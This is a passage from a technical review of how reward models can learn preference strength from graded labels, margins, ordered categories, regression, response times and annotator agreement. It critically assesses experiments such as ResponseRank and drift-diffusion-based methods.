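These gains are hard to attribute to preference strength. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, and each label contained a rough score for the winner, which a person comparing two clips doesn't provide. Any label between 0 and 1 also limits the gap the model learns between two clips' rewards, even if the label doesn't measure preference strength. Training with a constant label, such as 0.8 for every winner, would have shown how much of the gain came from that limit. Agents trained on the true reward did worse, although it contains all the information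 in the labels, so the labels must have helped partly by making the reward easier to learn from. The study does show that a deep reinforcement learning system can use graded labels without changing its loss function.

### Margins

A margin m is the amount by which the preferred clip's reward should exceed the other's. It enters the Bradley–Terry loss as a subtraction:

loss = −log logistic(Δ − m).

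The size of the gradient is logistic(m − Δ), where m is the margin and Δ is the gap between the two rewards. At a gap of 1, it is 0.27 with no margin, 0.50 with a margin of 1 and 0.88 with a margin of 3, so a larger margin pushes the rewards apart harder. The margin acts only as a soft minimum on the gap. With or without a margin, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is optimal. Even if one clip is only "slightly better" and the margin is 1, a gap of 10 gives a lower loss than a gap of 1.

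The final gap between the rewards depends on when training stops. If it stops once the gradient has shrunk to 0.05, the gaps are 2.94, 3.94 and 5.94 for margins of 0, 1 and 3. Tripling the margin from 1 to 3 makes the gap only about 1.5 times as large, and a longer run would bring that ratio closer to 1.

When answers about a pair of clips conflict, the loss has a minimum at a finite gap between the clips' rewards, but that gap needn't equal the margin. If 80% of the answers favour one clip and 20% the other, the best gap is 1.39 without a margin, 2.15 with a margin of 1 on every answer and 4.10 with a margin of 3 on every answer. The team also has to choose the margins in units of reward before it knows what range of rewards the network will produce.

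A simpler alternative to the margin is to multiply the loss of each comparison by a weight, for example 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the comparison three times. When the model can't fit every comparison, training favours those with higher weights, but the weights don't specify a larger difference in reward between the two behaviours.

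Margins are best known from Meta's language models. For Llama 2, according to Afsharrad and colleagues, the developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". They removed the margin for Llama 3, saying that its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. According to Liu and colleagues, annotators for Llama 3 still gave four grades, but the developers merged the top two and discarded all comparisons with the other grades. The grades therefore affected only which comparisons were used in training. Liu and colleagues object that this wastes answers that took annotators time to give. Meta's reason for removing the margin may also not apply to robotics, where a project often has only a few hundred comparisons.

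### Margins that allow for uncertainty

A fixed margin doesn't account for some questions being less clear than others. Khorasani and colleagues let the margin's effect depend on how uncertain people are about a question. They use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward is based on how much more probable training has made it. The rest of the loss has the same form as an ordinary reward model's, so the idea would also work there.

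Each prompt gets a scale q, which is meant to be larger when preferences are noisier. It can enter the loss in two places:

- Dividing only the gap gives Δ/q − m. With a margin of 3 and a scale of 2, the gap has to exceed 6.
- Dividing the gap and the margin together gives (Δ − m)/q. The gap still has to exceed 3, but the loss responds half as strongly to a small change around that point.

It makes sense to divide only the gap if people judge the strength of a preference relative to their own uncertainty, and to divide both if "much better" means the same difference in reward for every prompt.

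The scale is hard to learn because doubling it can look the same as doubling the rewards. Khorasani and colleagues prove that comparisons with known margins can separate the two only if no set of scores has differences equal to those margins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Margins of 1, 1 and 2 are the differences between scores of 2, 1 and 0, so the scale can't be learned from them. Margins of 1, 1 and 1 fit no set of scores, so they would meet the condition. In HelpSteer3, only 12 of 22,756 prompts met it. The proof also assumes that the exact value of (Δ − m)/q is known for each comparison, but nobody observes that value.

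Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one small network to predict the scale, between ½ and 2, from features of the prompt. First, they split the prompts into five groups and train five preliminary models, each on four of the groups. They then compare each model's gaps on the group it hasn't seen with the required margins. The network tends to give a larger scale to prompts where the gaps fall short. They acknowledge that the gaps may fall short because the task is difficult or the preliminary model has an error, not because the annotators were uncertain.

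Their best version divided both the gap and the margin by a learned scale, and also corrected for answer length. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a separate reward model scored its answers higher than those of ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 test prompts. The figure was 54.8% for fixed margins, 55.8% with the learned scale but no length correction, and 56.6% with the length correction but a constant scale. The learned scale and the length correction therefore made little difference unless they were combined. Each method was trained only once, with the same random seed, so the smaller differences could change in a repeat.

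A robotics team might do better to learn one scale per person. If five people each answer 100 questions, the team can learn each scale from 100 answers, whereas most prompts in HelpSteer3 have only one comparison.

### Ordered categories

An ordered-category model uses only the order of the grades and learns from the data how large a gap each grade stands for. Suppose people can answer "much better", "slightly better" or "about equal" for the left clip, and likewise for the right. The person perceives the gap with logistic noise and chooses a grade according to the thresholds it passes. If the thresholds are c₁ and c₂, then

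P(left much better) = logistic(Δ − c₂)

P(left slightly better) = logistic(Δ − c₁) − logistic(Δ − c₂)

P(about equal) = logistic(Δ + c₁) − logistic(Δ − c₁).

The formulas for the right clip are the same with −Δ in place of Δ. The loss is the negative log probability of the person's answer.

With thresholds of 0.5 and 2 and a gap of 1, the person answers "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 35% and "about equal" 20%, and prefers the wrong clip 18% of the time. A single answer of "slightly better" is most likely at a gap of 1.25, halfway between the thresholds, and "about equal" is most likely at 0. "Much better" has no such peak, because it keeps getting more likely as the gap grows. A slider has the same limitation at its ends.

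The formula for "much better" is the margin loss with a margin of c₂. A margin of c₁ gives the probability that the left clip is *at least* slightly better. A margin loss therefore treats "slightly better" as "slightly better or more", so it sets no upper limit on the gap.

Statisticians developed this model long before anyone trained reward models. Henry Scheffé (1952) analysed comparisons in which judges graded their preference on a numerical scale, treating the grades as equally spaced numbers. Rao and Kupper (1967) added a threshold for ties to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the same formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for three-way choice. Alan Agresti's *Analysis of ordinal paired comparison data* (1992) extended Bradley–Terry to any number of ordered grades without assuming equal steps. In robotics, *POLAR* (2022), a set of algorithms for learning from people's feedback, models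 ratings of single actions with ordered thresholds and assumes that those ratings are noisier than comparisons.

Afsharrad and colleagues applied the model to neural reward models, training the thresholds together with the network. To keep the thresholds in order, the program stores the logarithm of each step between neighbouring thresholds, so no step can become negative. It can also force the thresholds for the two sides to mirror each other, which suits robot clips because it is usually random which one appears on the left.

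The thresholds don't remove the need to limit the gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every comparison falls in the right range, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. When they trained without a limit, the thresholds kept growing. They therefore add a penalty,

λ × (sum of the squared thresholds),

and found that values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. The engineer's choice of λ thus influences the overall size of the gaps, as it does in other methods, but the engineer no longer has to decide how many times larger "much better" is than "slightly better".

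Liu and colleagues had argued against models with thresholds, saying that each threshold is another setting to tune and that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people will call a tie. Learning the thresholds from the data answers most of the first objection. The second is fair if the agent only needs to rank its options, but thresholds also link each grade to a size of difference in reward, which matters when outcomes are uncertain.

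To test the method, Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two HelpSteer datasets, which have seven grades including a tie, and scored each on two benchmarks. The version with mirrored thresholds had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its accuracy averaged 71.1% across all 12, compared with 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. Each figure comes from one training run per model and dataset, and the ranking varied between combinations. On one benchmark, soft labels came first with one model and last with another. The main comparison also omits plain Bradley–Terry training, so it doesn't show what the grades added.

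A smaller comparison does include plain training, and on one benchmark the model with thresholds made 282 mistakes while the plain one made 433. Afsharrad and colleagues also stress that the average size of a mistake fell by 87%, from a reward gap of 3.8 to 0.5. That figure is weaker evidence, because the two models don't share a unit of reward and the penalty on the thresholds tends to keep the gaps small. Dividing the average size of each model's mistakes by its typical reward gap would have been a fairer test.

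The model with thresholds was also better at predicting which grade people would give. On 448 held-out comparisons, it chose the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the other losses, but none of these chose the exact grade more than 16% of the time or came within one grade more than 49% of the time. So the grades have to shape the rewards during training, because adding thresholds afterwards can't make up the difference. When they introduced a systematic error by moving all the grades by one level, the benchmark score stayed roughly the same because the thresholds moved too. This wouldn't help if half the annotators were strict and half were generous, since all of them share one set of thresholds.

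### Regression on the reward gap

If the answer is already a number, such as a slider position or an amount of money, the network can learn to predict it. With ψ for the answer and s for the person's saturation gap, the squared-error loss is

loss = (ψ − Δ/s)².

Squared error is lowest when the reward gap equals sψ. Training this way is the neural-network counterpart of Wilde and colleagues' slider model, because minimising squared error is the same as finding the most probable rewards under Gaussian noise of constant size. It also makes the same assumptions about how people use the slider. At either end of the slider, the program should penalise only gaps that are too small, since a full push means "this much or more".

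Regression gives finite gaps even when the answers all fit one ordering. Suppose a person puts A ahead of B by 0.2, B ahead of C by 0.2 and A ahead of C by 0.9. Bradley–Terry has no finite best-fitting gaps here. With s set to 1, regression makes the two small gaps 0.37 each and the large one 0.73. Each prediction differs from the person's answer by 0.17, so the team can see that the answers don't add up, perhaps because the person exaggerates large differences.

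The method needs care in three places. First, the error must be in the units of the answer. If the program minimises (sψ − Δ)² and also learns s, it can reduce the loss to 0 by setting s and all the rewards to 0. With the formula as given, the team can fix s at 1 for one person and learn it for everyone else. Second, one wrong answer can strongly affect training. If someone confuses left and right, the gradient of the squared error grows with the size of the mistake, while the gradient of the loss on a binary answer never exceeds 1. Using the absolute error limits the influence of any single answer. Third, large answers dominate the loss. A 10% error on an answer of 100 dollars adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as a 10% error on an answer of one dollar. Christiano and colleagues met a related problem when they trained on exact scores.

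### Matching the loss to the labels

The same two answers can lead to quite different rewards. The table shows the gap that minimises each loss for a single answer, using codes of ordinary size.

| Loss | Code for "slightly better" | Best gap | Code for "much better" | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Margin | 1 | None, larger is always better | 3 | None, larger is always better |
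| Ordered categories | Between 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 | Above 2 | None, larger is always better |
| Regression | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An ordered-category model is the safest default for verbal grades, because the team doesn't have to invent a number for each phrase. The model needs enough answers in every grade to place the thresholds between grades, so a project with few comparisons should merge rare grades. If people use the grades differently, the model can have separate thresholds for each person, as long as each person answers enough questions.

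Soft labels suit cases where several people judged the same pair and the team wants to predict what share of them would choose each clip. The label is then the share who chose it. Soft labels are also a reasonable way to record ties. When a soft label stands for one person's "slightly better", its value is a guess, and the team should at least retrain with different values to see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

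A margin takes one line of code and is worth trying if the agent mainly needs the order of its options and the grades only serve to emphasise the clearest comparisons. It is a poor choice for the fast path and the collision, where what the robot should do depends on the ratio of two gaps.

Regression suits labels given as slider positions or amounts of money, provided the model treats the slider's ends separately and fits a scale for each person. If the numbers look unreliable but a larger number still tends to mean a stronger preference, the team can group them into a few grades and use a model for ordered categories, or use a loss that depends only on how the comparisons rank by strength.

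## Using response times and agreement as signs of strength

People usually choose a cup on its saucer over a cup on the floor immediately, but they may hesitate between a centred cup and one slightly off-centre. A program can time every answer without adding anything to the screen or any work for the person. It can also count how many people agree, but this requires several people to judge the same pair. Both measures give only indirect evidence of how strong a preference is.

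### How evidence builds up to a choice

The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology describes how people's choices relate to the time they take. In this model, a person comparing two clips gathers evidence, starting from zero. The evidence drifts towards the better clip at a rate equal to the reward gap Δ, with random fluctuations. If it reaches a boundary at a, the person chooses clip 1, and if it reaches −a, they choose clip 2. The time taken to reach a boundary is the *decision time*. The recorded response time also includes *non-decision time*, in which the person takes in the two clips.

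If a choice of clip 1 counts as 1 and a choice of clip 2 as −1, and the noise has unit size, the model gives

P(person chooses clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ))

mean choice = tanh(aΔ)

mean decision time = (a / Δ) × tanh(aΔ).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap multiplied by 2a. Dividing the second by the third cancels the tanh terms:

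mean choice / mean decision time = Δ / a.

The mean choice divided by the mean decision time is therefore proportional to the reward gap. The table shows what dividing by decision time adds when the boundary is 1.

| Reward gap | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.17 | 6 |

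When the gap grows from 2 to 3, the mean choice hardly changes, but the mean decision time falls by almost a third. Suppose a person answers two questions twenty times each, one with a gap of 2 and the other with a gap of 3. There is about a two-in-three chance that the person picks the better clip all forty times, and then the choices can't show which gap is larger. The average times still differ by about 0.15, with a standard error of 0.08. But at a gap of 2, decision times have a standard deviation of 0.32 around a mean of 0.48, so a single fast answer is only weak evidence of a strong preference.

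The boundary a measures how cautious a person is. More cautious people take longer and choose more consistently. If two people both have a gap of 2 but boundaries of 1 and 2, the ratio is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so each person has their own scale, as with the slider. Choices alone distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because they give an estimate of 2aΔ, which is 4 for the first person and 8 for the second. Multiplying the two estimates gives 2Δ², which doesn't depend on a, so in principle a program that has both can recover the gap.

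Non-decision time is a bigger problem for robot videos, because people who compare them probably spend most of the recorded time watching. If non-decision time adds 0.3 to both mean times in the example, the ratios for gaps of 2 and 3 become 1.23 and 1.58, and the second gap looks only 1.3 times as large as the first. A team could start the clock when both clips have finished, although some people will have decided before then.

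### Learning from choices and times together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio to learn preferences. Their program shows a person a series of pairs of options to find the person's favourite before a time budget runs out. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the average decision time over repeated answers. It then estimates the weights from these ratios by linear regression.

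Response times help most when preferences are strong. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) derive how quickly the error shrinks with and without them. For one repeated question and a boundary of 1, their formulas imply that reaching the same error from choices alone takes about 1.8 times as many answers as from choices and times when the gap is 1, 7 times as many when it is 2, and 34 times as many when it is 3. The factor grows exponentially because contrary answers, which carry the information about the preference's size, become exponentially rare.

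Response times could help with collisions, where counting people's mistakes can't distinguish a gap of 9 from one of 20. The drift-diffusion model's choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula when its boundary is ½. With that boundary, the mean decision times for these gaps are 0.056 and 0.025. The first is more than twice the second, a difference that is measurable in principle, but both times are so short that small variations in how long people take to watch the clips could hide it.

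To test their method, Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of choices and response times, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. The program made fewer mistakes about the favourite option when it used times as well as choices. A choice-only method designed to ask about close pairs did even worse than using choices alone, partly because people take longer to answer those, which uses up the time budget. Using whole response times instead of decision times made almost no difference. This result is reassuring about non-decision time, but finding a favourite requires only the order of the rewards, which a distorted ratio can preserve. The formula that removes the boundary by combining two estimates performed well less consistently than the simple ratio.

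Li and colleagues' method needs several answers to each question, whereas most preference datasets hold one answer per pair. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the mean decision time t for any pair. With Y for the choice (1 or −1) and a boundary of 1, the obvious loss is

loss = (Y − t × Δ)².

Its average is lowest when Δ equals the mean choice divided by t, so any error in t distorts the gap. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the true mean time 0.48, but the network predicts 0.60. The fitted gap is then 0.96 / 0.60, or about 1.6. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction:

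loss = (Y − (T − t) × Δ₀ − t × Δ)².

T is the time the person took, and Δ₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap, for instance from a model trained on choices alone. If the predicted time t is too long, T − t is negative on average, which offsets much of the error. With a first estimate of 1.5, the fitted gap in the example is 1.9. The remaining error is proportional to the error in t times the error in Δ₀, so it disappears if either is exact. Statisticians call a loss with this protection against first-order errors *Neyman-orthogonal*.

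Sawarni and colleagues tested the loss on weighted sums of features, on random neural networks and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images generated from text. For the images, they simulated a person's choices and response times with a drift-diffusion process, using an existing reward model's scores to set the reward gaps. The corrected loss led to smaller errors in the learned rewards and better choices between new images than the obvious loss or training on choices alone. But this simulation and Li and colleagues' both generated answers from the same equations that the learning method assumes. The results therefore show that the methods work if people behave as the model describes, but not how closely people do so.

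### Predicting a new person's choices

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses real people's response times. Its network is meant to predict a new person's answer to a question from a few of that person's earlier comparisons, without retraining.

Their data came from an experiment in which 42 people each answered 60 to 200 questions about food. Each option was a gamble between two foods, and people received one at random from the option they chose. They had previously rated every food from −10 to 10. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on most of the participants and tested it on the others. The table shows how often it predicted the right choice.

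| Examples from the new people | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In a simulation, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for unfamiliar kinds of people, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for kinds it had seen in training. The food experiment is more relevant because its response times are real. But it only measures how well the network predicts people's choices, so it doesn't show that the network learned the right sizes for the gaps. A run with shuffled times would help show whether the gain came from the times themselves.

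Sun and colleagues argue that adapting to new people from binary labels alone is impossible, even with unlimited examples. Their proof covers a simplified network that applies one fixed linear rule to an average of each person's answers, and the limit comes from that rule. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons determine a person's reward function almost completely if the person follows the Bradley–Terry model, so a network with a more flexible rule could use those comparisons to adapt.

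### Ranking comparisons by strength

All three methods convert times into gaps with a formula, and the formula fails if people don't follow it. ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, assumes only that within a suitable group of comparisons, a faster answer tends to mean a stronger preference. It can also use other signs of strength, such as agreement, and works in five steps:

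1. Group the comparisons so that the sign means roughly the same thing throughout each group. For response times, this usually means one group per annotator, because some people are slower than others. Groups can also separate long texts from short ones, or one labelling session from another.
2. Put the preferred behaviour first in every comparison, so that its reward gap should be positive.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, for example from the fastest answer to the slowest.
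4. Add a *virtual anchor* at the bottom of each ranking. This is an imaginary comparison whose gap is fixed at 0.
5. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of each ranking. Earlier it ranked behaviours by their rewards, but here it ranks comparisons by their reward gaps. For two comparisons with gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂, the probability that the first is strongest, the second next and the anchor last is

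P = exp(Δ₁) / (exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1) × exp(Δ₂) / (exp(Δ₂) + 1).

Each 1 stands for the anchor, since exp(0) = 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of P.

Suppose an annotator quickly picks a centred cup over one on the floor, and slowly picks a centred cup over an off-centre one. If the reward model gives these comparisons reward gaps of 3 and 0.4, the ranking that puts the quick choice above the slow one has a probability of 0.53 and a loss of 0.63. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is 0.06 and the loss is 2.77. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.56 in both cases, because it uses only which cup was preferred, not how quickly the annotator chose it.

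The model learns the direction of each preference from the anchor, because a negative gap would put a comparison below the anchor and make the ranking less probable. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. A team can therefore include answers that have no sign of strength by giving each one its own group. In larger groups, the loss behaves much like a Bradley–Terry term for every comparison plus a term for every pair of comparisons. The pair terms push the stronger comparison towards the larger gap, and they provide the same kind of information as a distinguishability query without anyone having to answer one.

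A ranking doesn't determine the ratio between two gaps. In the cup example, doubling all the gaps lowers the loss further, and gaps of 4 and 3 would fit the order as well as gaps of 40 and 3. As with distinguishability queries, finding the ratio requires comparisons of intermediate strength.

The program also has to put comparisons with equal signs of strength in separate rankings, because a ranking can't order them. It leaves out answers in which the annotator found the options equally good, although these are good evidence that the gap between them is small. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest adding these answers in future work.

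### Measuring whether a model has learned the gaps

Accuracy, the share of held-out choices that a model predicts correctly, depends only on the direction of each gap. To measure size separately, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the *Pearson Distance Correlation*. It takes random pairs of items and calculates the correlation between

|true reward of A − true reward of B| and |predicted reward of A − predicted reward of B|.

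A value of 1 means the sizes of the predicted gaps are exactly proportional to those of the true gaps, apart from a possible constant, and 0 means the two are not linearly related. Multiplying all the predicted rewards by 10 or adding 5 to them does not change the value. The measure complements accuracy but can't replace it, because it ignores signs and a model that reverses every preference can still score 1.

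A model can score above 0 without any direct information about strength. Suppose three trajectories have true rewards of 0, 1 and 100, and a model that has learned only their order predicts 0, 1 and 2. The true gaps are 1, 99 and 100, and the predicted gaps are 1, 1 and 2. Their correlation is about 0.51, because the order alone implies that the gap between the worst and the best is the largest. A new method should therefore be compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training as well as with 0. The measure also requires the true rewards, which are rarely available outside simulations, although Kaufmann and colleagues propose an approximation for real data.

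### Tests with simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial items with 20 features, using a random neural network as the true reward function. They ran each condition 100 times, with 50 training comparisons per run. They assigned the comparisons to five simulated annotators and multiplied each annotator's response times by a different random number, so that some annotators were much slower than others.

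They simulated the answers in three ways. In the first, choices and times had no noise, apart from the differences in speed. In the second, choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and times were noisy. In the third, both came from a drift-diffusion process, with noisier times. The simulated people chose the worse item about 8% of the time in the second and third.

ResponseRank needed only 61–83% as many comparisons to match the results of Bradley–Terry training on the full data. The table gives the average correlation between true and predicted gaps, followed by accuracy, for models trained on all 50 comparisons.

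| Method | No noise | Noisy choices and times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.50, 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.56, 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, all annotators in one group | 0.42, 73.3% | 0.38, 71.0% | 0.33, 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.27, 69.0% | 0.26, 67.3% | 0.23, 67.2% |
| Regression on times | 0.23, 64.2% | 0.24, 64.8% | 0.37, 71.4% |

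Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the advantage came from the information in the times and not just from training on rankings. Training with shuffled times also did much worse than ignoring the times. In the drift-diffusion condition, real times raised accuracy by 1.4 points over ignoring them, while shuffled times lowered it by 9.1. A team that isn't sure its response times are informative could therefore lose more accuracy than it gains by using them.

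Grouping by annotator was essential. With everyone in one group, ResponseRank treated slow annotators' preferences as weak and did worse than Bradley–Terry. (According to the paper's text, this version did slightly better than Bradley–Terry, but in its tables it did clearly worse.) The regression method, which converts times to gaps with a fixed formula, did even worse than ungrouped ResponseRank in the first two conditions, but slightly better in the drift-diffusion one. When all the annotators worked at the same speed and the formula was right, regression did slightly better than ResponseRank, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.66 in the condition without noise. However, ResponseRank doesn't need the right formula.

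### Agreement, stated strength and time on real text data

Results from real annotators were more mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Four annotators judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. The dataset also records how long they took.

To imitate ordinary data collection, the program kept one randomly chosen annotator's preference for each pair and dropped the ties. It then trained Llama 3.1 8B as a reward model 30 times per method. The main test was RewardBench 2, a benchmark that uses questions from outside MultiPref to check whether a reward model gives better answers higher scores.

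| Training method | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 52.6 | |
| ResponseRank, annotator agreement | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| ResponseRank, random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |

With the agreement score, the model matched the final Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs. The agreement score combines how much annotators agree with how strongly they say they prefer an answer. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes on one side from those on the other, and divides by four. If two annotators clearly prefer one answer, a third slightly prefers it and the fourth slightly prefers the other, the score is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5.

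Each agreement score requires judgements from four people, so using fewer pairs didn't reduce the number of labels. With the same labour, a team could have collected one judgement each on up to four times as many pairs, but the experiment doesn't compare these options. A robotics project with only one judge can't use agreement.

The gain also doesn't show that the model learned preference strength. Agreement could help by emphasising pairs with reliable labels, which would improve the order of the rewards even if their sizes were wrong. For example, four people would all prefer a centred cup to an off-centre one, and a centred cup to one on the floor. If they all called both preferences clear, the two pairs would receive the same score, even if the second preference was much stronger. If four people had strong preferences but were evenly split, the score would be 0.

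In one control, Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether a simpler loss could use the same information. They turned the agreement scores into soft labels and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The benchmark score rose by 0.5 points, which was not significant. A second version, whose labels used the average opinion of all four annotators, scored 0.4 points below ordinary training. Giving the model the extra opinions was therefore not enough to raise the score. This may be partly because of how the labels were coded, since four slight preferences for the same answer become a label of 0.75, even though all four annotators chose that answer.

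Another control shuffled some of the agreement scores, and ResponseRank performed worse than Bradley–Terry when half were shuffled. Rankings of only two comparisons were much less sensitive to shuffling, but gained less when the scores were correct. Short rankings are therefore safer when the sign of strength is doubtful. Missing scores did less damage than wrong ones, and ResponseRank's advantage on RewardBench 2 disappeared only when about three-quarters were missing.

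Stated strength helped less than one might expect, given that annotators reported it directly. The gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance (p = 0.41). With only two grades, the program had to pair a slight preference with a clear one from the same annotator. A third of the comparisons had no partner and went into groups of their own, where the grade had no effect. Annotators may also have used the two grades inconsistently. The version with a random order scored 5.5 points lower, which suggests that the grades carried some information. However, that comparison favours the grades, because fewer usable rankings also leave less room for harm.

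Response times were no better than a random order, probably because they also included the time annotators spent grading their preference, judging several qualities separately and writing justifications. The correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.05 across the dataset and typically −0.08 within one annotator's answers. Response time correlated much more strongly with the length of the text (0.47).

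Kaufmann and colleagues tried to correct for reading time by comparing only texts of similar length. This weakened the correlation with agreement from −0.08 back to −0.05. Longer texts tended to produce slightly weaker preferences, so part of the little information in the response times came from text length. The result shows that times from an ordinary labelling form can be useless as a sign of preference strength, but this may not hold for short robot clips with two buttons, where the program can time the choice alone.

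Two features of the set-up limit what can be concluded from the scores. Kaufmann and colleagues chose their training settings partly from RewardBench 2 results, though they used the same settings for all methods. The scores also depended on the length of training. On held-out MultiPref pairs, Bradley–Terry training was 74.2% accurate after two passes over the data and 70.9% after three, a larger difference than most of the strength signals made. On RewardBench 2, its score was higher after three passes (52.6) than after two (51.1).

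### Control tasks with strength from simulated returns

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether ResponseRank leads to better behaviour, using three simulated robots from MuJoCo (HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d) and a driving task in which a car merges onto a motorway. A program, rather than people, compared the clips. It computed each clip's *return*, which is its total true reward with later steps counting slightly less, then preferred the clip with the higher return and ranked comparisons by the difference between the two returns. The experiment therefore tests what ResponseRank can do with an accurate order of strengths, not whether people can supply one.

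Agents at various stages of ordinary training produced the clips, each up to 50 steps long. For every task, the program drew 5,000 pairs, trained the reward model on 4,000 and kept 1,000 to check it. Since differences in return are comparable throughout a task, the program didn't need to group the comparisons and ranked them in random sets of 16. New agents then learned from the finished reward model using PPO. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

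| Task | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walker2d | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Merging | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

ResponseRank had the higher average in three of the four tasks, but the intervals overlap in all of them. The Swimmer runs varied so much that the interval extends below zero, even though the result looks striking. ResponseRank reached a higher peak reward during training in all four tasks, but a team couldn't rely on that, because picking the best moment to stop requires the true reward.

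The reward models differed little in accuracy on the held-out comparisons. Both methods scored above 99% for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and about 84% for merging, while accuracy rose from 94.8% to 97.9% for Swimmer. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that ResponseRank's rewards may be easier for an agent to learn from even when they predict the same choices. That would fit the merging task, but they didn't measure it.

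Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with three levels of noise in the rewards, which made both the choices and the strengths less reliable. ResponseRank had a higher final average than Bradley–Terry training in 12 of 16 combinations of task and noise level, counting the runs without noise. It was ahead at every level in Swimmer and merging. In Walker2d it fell behind as the noise grew, with 2,042 against 2,979 at the second-highest level and 1,637 against 2,392 at the highest. They say ResponseRank does worse only when learning in general deteriorates, but 2,979 was Bradley–Terry training's best final average in that task. They describe these experiments as small, and they didn't run a version with shuffled strengths, so even the consistent gain in merging could come from training on rankings and not from the strengths.

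## Checking that strength labels can be trusted

In Kaufmann and colleagues' control tasks, a program computed each strength from the true reward. A person may instead place the slider almost at random, favour the right-hand clip or use only the slider's two ends. These faults produce different patterns in the answers, and a team can check for most of them in a pilot before training a reward model.

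### Repeated pairs

The team should start by finding out whether people give the same strength twice. The program shows some pairs again without announcing it, after enough time for people to forget their first answer. If x₁ and x₂ are the two slider positions for a pair, the standard deviation σ of the noise in a single answer follows from

σ² = average of (x₁ − x₂)² / 2.

The formula divides by 2 because both answers contain noise. The estimate of σ is typically off by about 22% with ten repeats and 10% with fifty, so pooling repeats from several people helps.

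Wilde and colleagues chose their noise level, σ, by testing predictions on held-out answers rather than by repeating questions. Three people each answered two sets of ten random questions with the slider and one set of ten with a three-way choice, all about the drink-serving robot arm. For each σ from 0.05 to 1.00, in steps of 0.05, the program learned each person's weights from one slider set and the three-way choices, then measured how well those weights predicted the answers in the other slider set. Predictions were best at σ = 0.35, on a slider that runs from −1 to 1.

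Noise with σ = 0.35 is large, given that placing the handle uniformly at random would produce a standard deviation of 0.58. If a person's exact answer is 0.3, this noise moves the handle past the middle about one time in five. On a slider with steps of 0.1, about 16% of the answers land on the wrong side and another 8% land exactly in the middle. Sizes are even less reliable than directions. If the exact answers to two questions are 0.3 and 0.6, the question with the weaker preference gets the higher reading 27% of the time.

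People may be more consistent than this, because the pilot's σ covers everything the model can't explain, including features missing from the engineer's list and people who don't move the handle in proportion to the reward gap. Asking people about the same pair more than once would measure their inconsistency separately. If that gave a σ of 0.15, inconsistency would account for only 18% of the pilot's variance, and the team should improve the model before it blames the judges. The pilot is also small, with 30 held-out answers in all.

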